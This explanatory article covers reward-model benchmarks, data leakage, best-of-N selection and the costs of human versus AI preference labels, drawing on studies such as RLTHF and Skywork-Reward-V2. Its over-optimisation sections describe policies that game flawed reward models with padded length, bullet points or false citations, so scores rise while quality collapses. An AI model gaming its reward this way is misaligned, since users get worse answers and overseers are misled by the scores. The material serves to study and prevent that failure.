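| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 situations | 89.3 | Not reported |
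| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs labelled by people | 79.8 | Not reported |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 checkable answers each | 87.2 | Not reported |

Other AI systems have scored higher. A larger version of Skill-RM scored 85.2 on JudgeBench, and OpenAI's general reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 in 2025. The top scores on RM-Bench are already close to the maximum.

Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-answer item in RewardBench 2 into three pairs. If its errors were independent, a model that picks the right answer in 90% of these pairs would pick it from all four only about 73% of the time, because it has to beat all three wrong answers. A model with a pairwise score in the nineties can therefore be weaker than the one that scores 86.5 in the table.

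Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a reward model's confidence is justified. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that models with high RewardBench 2 scores tend to be well calibrated, but the relationship is imperfect. A developer who plans to use the size of the gap between two responses' scores should check calibration separately.

Researchers keep adding benchmarks for particular kinds of work. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists tests for web agents, images and answers based on retrieved documents, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) covers long research reports. A developer with a specific product may learn more from one of these benchmarks than from a general score.

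### Leakage between training and test prompts

A benchmark score is too high if the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of new pairs, but 5% of the test pairs were also in its training data and it has memorised them. Its measured accuracy will be 76.25%, which puts it ahead of an equally good model that wasn't trained on any of the test pairs.

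Public datasets draw on the same few collections of prompts, so overlap can occur by accident, as it did between HelpSteer2-Preference and RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues point out a second kind of leakage. Many reward-model benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later give to the trained policy. A strong correlation between the reward model's benchmark score and the policy's test score may then come partly from the shared prompts. To avoid this, they took about 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts from unreleased human conversations and checked all of them for overlap with 20 widely used tests.

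A reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference may have an advantage on RewardBench 2, even if no prompt appears in both, because the users and their requests are similar. RewardBench 2's unreleased conversations came from WildChat, which also supplied the English general and science prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference.

To prevent leakage within a dataset, a developer should split it by conversation before training, so that turns from the same conversation can't end up in both the training and test sets. The developer also needs to search for reworded copies as well as exact ones. Once a developer has used the test prompts to choose settings or saved versions of the model, those prompts are no longer held out, even though the model never trained on them.

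### Selecting the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers, tests the reward model in actual use. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per prompt. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 tended to choose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

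This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate weak reward models from strong ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can help choose between two strong models, because a correlation across models of widely varying quality can be high even if the order of the best ones is mostly due to chance.

The relationship is also less certain outside these seven tests. *PRMB* (2026) used counselling conversations and measured how closely the selected answers resembled those of real counsellors. The reward models' ranking on this task had a correlation of 0.633 with their ranking on RewardBench 2 and 0.700 with their ranking on PRMB's own benchmark. The reported significance levels imply that the study tested only nine reward models, so the difference between the two correlations means little. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that RMB found only a weak correlation between ordinary pairwise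 accuracy and a model's later alignment quality.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model that works well for choosing among 16 answers may fail with 256, because a wider search is more likely to find an answer that the model scores too highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward score continues to rise while true quality falls.

In an invented example, the true quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. One answer in 100 contains a trick, such as an impressive but false citation. The reward model scores the answers with tricks at 5, but their true quality is −2.

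| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one has the trick | Average reward score of the selected answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.60 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.83 | −1.63 |

This reward model would be right on about 98% of random pairs of answers, because few pairs contain the trick. Held-out accuracy would therefore barely reflect the collapse.

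Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it can turn a rare trick into a habit. Developers often limit this by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here r is the reward score for answer y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, so it slows over-optimisation without correcting the reward model's mistake.

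*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The judges had nearly equal benchmark scores, and each supplied the rewards for training a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
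| Accuracy on PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choices on HelpSteer3 made for a wrong reason | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Reward score during training | Rose | Rose |
| Policy's scores on outside tests | Kept improving | Collapsed |

A judge might prefer a sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. The judge then gives the right label in the test, but the policy can earn rewards by adding bullet points to unsympathetic answers. The figures for wrong reasons are less certain than the accuracies because another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

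Across the policies in this study, the judges' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22–0.38 with policy quality, depending on the benchmark. The correlation is this low mostly because one policy collapsed. Recalculated from the published scores of the other six, it is 0.65–0.81. Seven policies are too few to establish how well accuracy usually predicts training results, but the collapse shows that a good benchmark score doesn't rule out such a failure.

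Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the two started from different models or were trained on different prompts, so some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results. The researchers advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model.

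For each run, Malik and colleagues reported results for the policy's best saved version. This is a sensible way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it doesn't show whether the policy got worse later in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". A developer who wants to see when this gap appears has to test saved versions throughout training, using people or checks that are not involved in the reward.

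### Three tests of the HelpSteer3 parts

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference (general, STEM and code) and the other on the multilingual part. They then used each reward model to train another copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as a policy. They did the same with an older NVIDIA reward model from the HelpSteer2-Preference project.

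| | English parts | Multilingual part | Older reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9 | 82.4 | 70.7 |
| RM-Bench, Easy | 92.1 | 86.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 71.1 | 80.0 | 48.0 |
| JudgeBench | 73.7 | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Policy's Arena Hard score (62.4 before training) | 87.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 |
| Average Arena Hard answer, in characters (3,020 before training) | 10,203 | 2,946 | 3,558 |

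The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench but produced the weakest policy. The older reward model scored lower than the multilingual one on both benchmarks but produced a better policy. In this small comparison, a developer relying on RM-Bench would have chosen the wrong reward model for Arena Hard. The English model did score highest on JudgeBench, but its lead over the multilingual one was only about 15 pairs out of 350, which could be chance.

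Response length explains much of the RM-Bench result. An item is Easy when the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and Hard when the wrong one is. When both answers were concise, the English model chose correctly 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong answer was longer, their accuracy fell to 59.8% and 78.3%. The two models were therefore about equally accurate on content, but the English one chose wrong answers because of their length far more often. Adding headings, bold text and lists to the longer wrong answer lowered the English model's accuracy by another 4.9 points and the multilingual model's by 1.6.

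This bias is common. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on a widely used preference dataset scored 87.6 on Easy items but 42.4 on Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

The English model probably learned from the labels to favour longer responses. In the English parts, preferred responses were 9–19% longer on average than rejected ones, compared with 4% in the multilingual part. The labels don't explain the effect of formatting as easily. The multilingual reward model was less sensitive to formatting, even though the difference in headings and bold text between preferred and rejected responses was larger in the multilingual part, with preferred responses having more of both.

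Reinforcement learning magnified the preference for length. The policy trained with the English reward model wrote answers over three times as long as before, and more than five times as long as the average response in the English training data. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, it also introduced the notation, explained each line, listed software and gave tips for composing. Wang and colleagues think a beginner might welcome these additions but acknowledge that not everyone would find them useful.

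Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on what readers want. The Arena Hard score rose, but it comes from an AI judge that may favour long answers, as the reward model does. The older reward model raised the score by 18 points with answers only 18% longer, so a large gain didn't require much longer answers. Having people compare the policies' answers, including some of similar length, could show how much of the English model's extra gain was real.

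These results also can't show that English labels are better than multilingual ones. The English parts have about four times as many pairs, and their prompts, vendors and annotators were different. Each policy also trained on prompts from its reward model's dataset, so the multilingual policy trained on non-English requests before a mostly English test. A reward model trained on all the parts combined scored 78.5 on RM-Bench and 68.9 on JudgeBench, lower than either of the separate models.

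### Which claims a dataset permits

Some claims can be tested only if the dataset's creators recorded the right information. For example, if the dataset gives each annotator a pseudonymous ID, a developer can leave some annotators out of training and check whether the reward model predicts their choices. HH-RLHF's public records don't include annotator IDs, so they don't allow this test.

Drawing conclusions about a whole dataset takes far fewer labels per pair than drawing conclusions about a single pair. Two labels on each of several hundred pairs give a useful agreement rate. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that a developer needs 28 to 97 labels on a single pair to estimate what share of people prefer one of its responses. The number depends on the confidence required, and the calculation assumes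 a true share between 30% and 70% and a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

| Dataset feature | Claim it permits | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels, kept separately | How often annotators agree, and roughly how accurate a reward model could be | Why they disagree, or what share of people prefer a response with only a few labels |
| Annotator identities | Whether the reward model predicts the choices of people left out of training | Whether those people resemble the intended users |
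| A random sample of requests from a known source | The reward model's average accuracy on that source, with a margin of error | Its accuracy on rare topics, or on requests from other sources |
| Untouched test prompts | Whether the reward model works on new prompts of the same kind | Whether it still works on answers from a policy trained to please it |
| The same pairs labelled by two methods | How the labelling method affects the reward model | Whether the result holds for other prompts and responses |
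| Fresh human labels on the trained policy's answers | Whether the reward model still agrees with people after training | Whether it will still agree after further training |

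## Dividing the budget between repeated labels, new items and AI annotators

A second label on an old pair, a first label on a new pair and an AI annotator's opinion all come out of the same budget. To compare them, a developer needs the cost of a usable pair, which can be several times the price of a label:

$$C = N\left(\frac{p\,k}{s} + r\right) + T$$

N is the number of usable pairs, p is the price of a label, and k is the number of labels kept for each pair. s is the share of purchased labels that pass quality checks, r is the cost of review per usable pair, and T is the cost of training and testing the reward models. Wang and colleagues kept three labels per response in HelpSteer2 and lost about half of all annotations, so k/s was about 6. At $1 per label, a pair would cost $6 before review. If a vendor charges only for labels that pass its own checks, its price already includes some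 of the cost of rejected labels, and s should reflect only the labels that the developer throws out.

### What a label costs

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. An AI label costs less than $0.01. The table compares these prices with figures from other projects.

| Kind of label | Price | Date and basis |
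|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker's comparison | About £0.55 | 2024: PRISM's pay for a 70-minute session, divided by 19 comparisons |
| Comparison by a small trained team | $0.10–0.70 | 2025: estimate for Skywork-Reward-V2 |
| Purchased human preference | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 | 2026: Lambert |
| Expert check of a hard mathematical solution | About $225 | 2025: Hard2Verify's two and a half hours, at Community Alignment's top rate of $90 an hour |
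| AI annotator's preference | Under $0.01 | 2026: Lambert |

The crowdworker and expert figures cover only pay, not vendor fees or management costs. The Skywork price is low partly because some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. A blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, estimates $0.30–0.67 per pair, or $300,000–670,000 for the million comparisons that Meta disclosed for Llama 2. It extrapolates from one earlier paper and leaves out management and quality control.

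Suppose a developer wants 10,000 usable pairs with three labels each and expects to discard half the labels. Suppose also that a person checks every usable pair once, at the price of a human label, and that training and testing cost $10,000. The assumptions about checking and about the cost of training and testing are invented.

| | Contractors at $1 | Specialists at $10 | AI annotator at $0.01 |
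|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | $60,000 | $600,000 | $600 |
| Human review | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Training and testing | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $710,000 | $20,600 |

AI labels cost a hundredth as much as the contractors' labels, but the whole project costs about a quarter as much with AI labels, because the developer still pays for review and training. With contractors, keeping three-quarters of the labels instead of half would save $20,000.

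The share of data a team keeps also changes during a contract. In the same book's chapter on preference data, Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Teams usually throw out more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. If the six batches are equal in size and a team keeps 30% of the first two and 80% of the other four, it keeps 63% overall. Halving the first two batches would raise this to 70%.

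Delays can waste money too. Vendors schedule their annotators weeks ahead, so a customer can't easily postpone a delivery. A team whose training pipeline isn't ready may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data they never used in a final model.

### What vendor revenue measures

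Human data may cost AI companies more than the computation for a final training run. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the reported computing costs of training leading 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs.

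This ratio is a rough guide to spending on reward models. The revenue total covers everything the vendors sell to all their customers, including answers for models to imitate and problems with checkable solutions. The compute total covers only the final training runs, not earlier experiments or the cost of building data centres. Both choices raise the ratio. The revenue total also excludes spending on annotators whom AI companies employ directly, which lowers the ratio.

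Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor. This can hardly describe total revenue, because Scale AI alone earned about $870 million in 2024, and 88-fold growth would mean the whole group had earned only tens of millions the year before.

The two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per item. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computation. At $100 each, human-made samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computation. But the developers may not have paid people for those samples, and labelling a preference takes much less work than making a sample. At $1 each, 140,000 preference labels would cost less than a third as much as the computation.

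Newer figures also don't show how much companies spend on labels for reward models. Scale AI expected $2 billion in sales for 2025, and Lambert reports roughly $100 million a year for Arena in 2026, which comes from evaluation.

### Another label or another pair

Information theory offers a simple way to compare a repeated label with a new item. Assume that either response is equally likely to be the better one, and that each annotator identifies it with probability q. One label then carries this many bits of information about the right answer:

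$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A label that is always right carries 1 bit of information, and one chosen by coin toss carries none. At 80% accuracy, a label carries about 0.28 bits. A majority of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, so it carries about 0.52 bits, or 0.17 per label.

| Accuracy of one label | Bits in one label | Bits in a majority of three | Bits per label in that majority |
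|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

At 80% accuracy, labelling three new pairs once each provides 0.83 bits of information, compared with 0.52 bits for a majority vote of three labels on one pair. The dataset with single labels contains more mistakes but gives the reward model more information in total. Repeated labelling is most wasteful when labels are already accurate.

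Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote count. A 3–0 vote is much stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote, which is no stronger than a single label. Keeping all three votes raises the total to 0.59 bits, or 0.20 per label. A developer who needs only the majority can save money by collecting two labels first and buying a third only when they differ. At 80% accuracy, this takes an average of 2.32 labels and gives the same majority.

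New pairs also cost money to prepare. If preparing a pair costs g and each label costs p, one label gives 0.28 bits for g + p, and three labels give 0.52 bits for g + 3p. Repetition gives more information per dollar when g is more than about 1.3p. A language model can write two short answers for far less than that, but a pair may cost more than the label if, for example, an expert has to write the prompt.

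### Where the calculation can mislead

The calculation assumes that every pair has one right answer, that annotators make independent errors and that all pairs are equally useful for training. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that the first assumption often fails for preference data. On a question of taste, a second label may reflect the view of a different part of the population instead of improving the estimate of one answer.

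If errors are not independent, new items can add very little. Liu and colleagues trained the same type of reward model on nearly 40 public preference datasets. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4 across seven benchmarks, while the one trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9. Some datasets may share the same biases, such as favouring longer responses, and others may contradict one another. New items also add less when they closely resemble existing ones.

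Wang and colleagues used at least three annotators per response in HelpSteer2 after early tests suggested that agreement mattered for training. They argue that noisy ratings can make it harder for a reward model to learn what deserves a high score. Repeated labels also let them find unreliable annotators and remove pairs with wide disagreement. The calculation leaves out these benefits. HelpSteer2 trained a better reward model than the single-annotator HelpSteer, but its prompts and responses also differed.

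Answering the question would require comparing about 10,000 pairs with three labels each against about 30,000 similar pairs with one label each, at the same total cost. Wang and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Until someone does, single labels are a reasonable default for training when new pairs are cheap and varied and the developer has another way to catch careless annotators.

Some test items need repeated labels, because a developer can't interpret a reward model's score without knowing how reliable the labels are, and reliability can't be measured from single labels. For ranking two reward models, it can still be better to spend the money on more items with one label each. If labels are 80% accurate and their errors are independent, 3,000 pairs with one label each separate two models about 30% more clearly than 1,000 pairs with three labels each.

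A developer with 12,000 labels could put one label on each of 9,000 training pairs, a second label on 500 of those pairs, and five labels on each of 500 test pairs. The developer could then use the 500 training pairs labelled twice to estimate how often annotators agree, to within about 4 percentage points.

### What more AI votes can't correct

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preferences are the reverse. Repeating labels reduces noise but not bias. Suppose that one pair in ten contains a false citation that leads every AI model to choose the wrong response, and that AI labels are otherwise perfect. A single AI vote is right 90% of the time, and so is a majority of five models. If individual people are right only 80% of the time but make independent errors, a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

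High agreement among AI annotators is weak evidence that they are right. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six language models compared pairs of responses to 300 Chinese prompts. The students agreed with one another on 77–80% of pairs, and the models did so on about 90–96%. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74% to 90%. The models apply a more uniform standard, but the experiment can't show how often they make the same mistake.

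Self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own answers, could also bias the labels in the TaP dataset. GPT-4 wrote one response to every prompt, because the researchers wanted at least one good answer, and also labelled the preferences. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to reward GPT-4's style as well as quality.

Even cheap AI labels can become expensive when every pair of responses is compared. TaP collected 65 responses to each of GPT-4's 27,715 prompts, which gives 2,080 possible pairs per prompt. At $0.01 per comparison, labelling every pair would cost about $580,000. TaP instead grouped similar responses and kept one from each of five groups, leaving ten pairs per prompt, which would cost about $2,800 in total at the same price. Presenting each pair in both orders, as TaP did to correct for position bias, doubles the cost.

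Comparisons of models trained on AI and human labels give mixed results. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a paper on AI annotation for online retail, cites tests on several tasks where models trained on AI labels consistently did worse. Lambert notes that academic studies of preference data often find similar performance, while leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. In most tests, chatbots trained on TaP did better than those trained on a human-labelled Chinese dataset. But TaP had about 15 times as many pairs, with different prompts and responses, and AI judges scored the results.

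### RLTHF: asking people about the doubtful labels

A mixed system can use AI annotators for most pairs and spend human labels where they are likeliest to change something. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested such a system on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their method works in rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair, following a written description of the task.
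2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support the label.
3. They trust the labels with strong support and reverse those that the reward model most strongly contradicts.
4. People label some of the remaining pairs with weak or negative support.
5. The next reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times to give it more weight. The researchers leave out many of the doubtful pairs.

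The team ran the rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled about 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to those of the model before preference training.

| Source of preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
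| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling by about two points in both tests. With 4,000 test prompts, gaps of this size are about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. RLTHF's larger lead over random selection on HH-RLHF is better evidence that the choice of pairs mattered.

However, Xu and colleagues used a reward model to alter the "human" labels in this experiment. They trained it on all the existing labels in the datasets, then reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They wanted to remove annotation errors, and the revised labels did train better chatbots (55.7% against 51.0% for the original HH-RLHF labels).

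The correction makes the experiment much easier than real annotation. The simulated annotators follow patterns that a reward model has already learned, so another reward model can reproduce their choices from fewer examples. Real people would disagree, and probably more often on the doubtful pairs that RLTHF sends them. The correction also used every human label in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could get the same result after buying only 6% of the labels.

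In the experiments with GPT-4o mini as the first annotator, five rounds raised accuracy on the corrected HH-RLHF labels from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without any human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without giving them extra weight or removing doubtful pairs. A few thousand good labels had almost no effect when far more AI labels outweighed them.

At $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, combining AI labels with 6% of HH-RLHF's human labels would cost about $11,000, compared with $161,000 for labelling everything by hand. This saving depends on the method working with real annotators. As with selected reasoning steps, it would be smaller if doubtful pairs take longer to judge.

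### Skywork-Reward-V2: a human-checked core

Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small core of pairs. Over eight rounds, the team tested its reward model on this core and looked for unchecked pairs that resembled its mistakes. The number of similar pairs retrieved depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human-checked choice:

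$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer added eight new pairs, a hesitant correct answer (p = 0.6) added four, and a confident correct answer (p = 0.9) added one. Several language models then labelled these pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide.

In the last stage, the team filtered tens of millions of further pairs without more human work, using two reward models, one of which had trained only on the human-checked core. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models, agreement was only 71% and 60%. The final curated set has 26 million pairs. For an experimental version, the team also reversed and reused labels from the 14 million discarded pairs.

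The size of the core is unclear. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 pairs, but also 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000–120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10–0.70 per pair, those annotations would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

The team tested the effect of human guidance on an early version of the data. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the uncurated pairs averaged 72.2 on the benchmarks. Filtering by AI alone raised this to 74.2, and filtering with human guidance to 79.0. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed gave 83.0. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs had almost no effect.

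A separate experiment examined how the annotators worked.

| Labels added to the starting data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| From people who saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| From people who also saw AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| From people who also used search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

The three groups of labels covered different pairs, and in an earlier check using different pairs had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided human labels is not evidence of improvement. Most of the overall gain came when annotators could look up facts and run code with an AI tool's help. People and AI produced the "human" core together, with a person making the final decision.

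On objective questions, the team found that AI annotators guided by human-checked examples matched the core's labels 93% of the time, while people without AI tools matched them 81% of the time. Annotators used AI tools to make the core's labels, so the comparison favours annotators who work the same way.

The method also narrows the range of opinion in the data. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when annotators couldn't tell which response was better. They acknowledge that their strict guidelines may miss minority preferences. Benchmarks whose questions mostly have right answers wouldn't reveal this loss.

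### Choosing a person or an AI for each item

RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2 both find doubtful items by looking at a reward model's scores. A developer can make the trade-off explicit by estimating how much a wrong label costs. If that cost is w, a person should label the item when

$$w\,(e_{\text{AI}} - e_{\text{person}}) > c_{\text{person}} - c_{\text{AI}}$$

where e is each annotator's chance of error and c is the price. Suppose that a wrong label does $5 of damage, a person costs $1 and is wrong 10% of the time, and an AI label costs $0.01. The person is worth paying when the AI's chance of error is above about 30%. The value of w is hard to estimate, but the formula shows why a difficult item shouldn't automatically go to a person. On an advanced mathematics problem, a contractor without the right training may be wrong more often than the AI. Liu and colleagues found AI tools more efficient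 and reliable than their annotators for mathematics and code. Such items need a specialist or a program that checks the answer.

An AI's own confidence can be a misleading estimate of its error rate, because several models can make the same error with high confidence. *The Differential Reasoning Router* describes widespread work on making such estimates more accurate. But if every model confidently treats a false citation as real, a rule that sends pairs to a person when confidence is low or models disagree will miss that pair.

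Random checks can find errors that an AI annotator doesn't flag. Suppose the AI labels 100,000 pairs and people relabel the 10,000 it is least sure of. People should also label 1,000 of the other 90,000, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's choices. If further review shows that the AI got 60 of those 1,000 wrong, there are about 5,400 errors among the 90,000 confident labels, give or take 1,300. At $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, the labelling costs $12,000 before the further review. The random check accounts for $1,000 of that and provides the only direct evidence about errors the AI doesn't flag.

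Questions of taste or values need a different rule, because the AI may have no error to find. In the earlier example of a 70/30 split between secular and religious comfort, single human labels preserve the split. If an AI annotator chooses the secular response 95% of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of 2.94 instead of 0.85, which reflects a near-consensus that doesn't exist. People should label these pairs even when the AI is confident and its choice matches the majority's.

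### A $50,000 plan

Liu and colleagues give a worked budget of $50,000, but the items they list would cost tens of thousands of dollars more. They allot $25,000 to 50,000 human-checked pairs, and the 500,000 AI labels they suggest, at $0.05 each, would use up the other $25,000. That leaves nothing for the several million automatically filtered pairs they include at $0.01 each. The budget also omits repeated labels, discarded labels and training.

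The plan below covers these costs, using $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label. The quantities are illustrative.

| Purchase | Human labels kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful or contested training pairs, one label each | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Second labels on some of these pairs | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 test pairs, five labels each | 5,000 | $5,000 |
| Random checks of confident AI labels | 2,000 | $2,000 |
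| Human labels lost to quality checks (a quarter of those bought) | None | $6,000 |
| AI labels on 300,000 pairs, in both orders | None | $6,000 |
| Review, training and testing | None | $10,000 |
| Reserve for comparisons of the trained policy's answers | Not yet known | $10,000 |

The right balance depends on the early labels. If the second labels show that annotators rarely agree, the developer should stop buying new pairs until the instructions are clearer. If the random checks find few AI errors, some of the money for human training labels can go to the reserve. The developer should hold the reserve until the policy has trained, because it pays for judgements of answers that don't exist until then.
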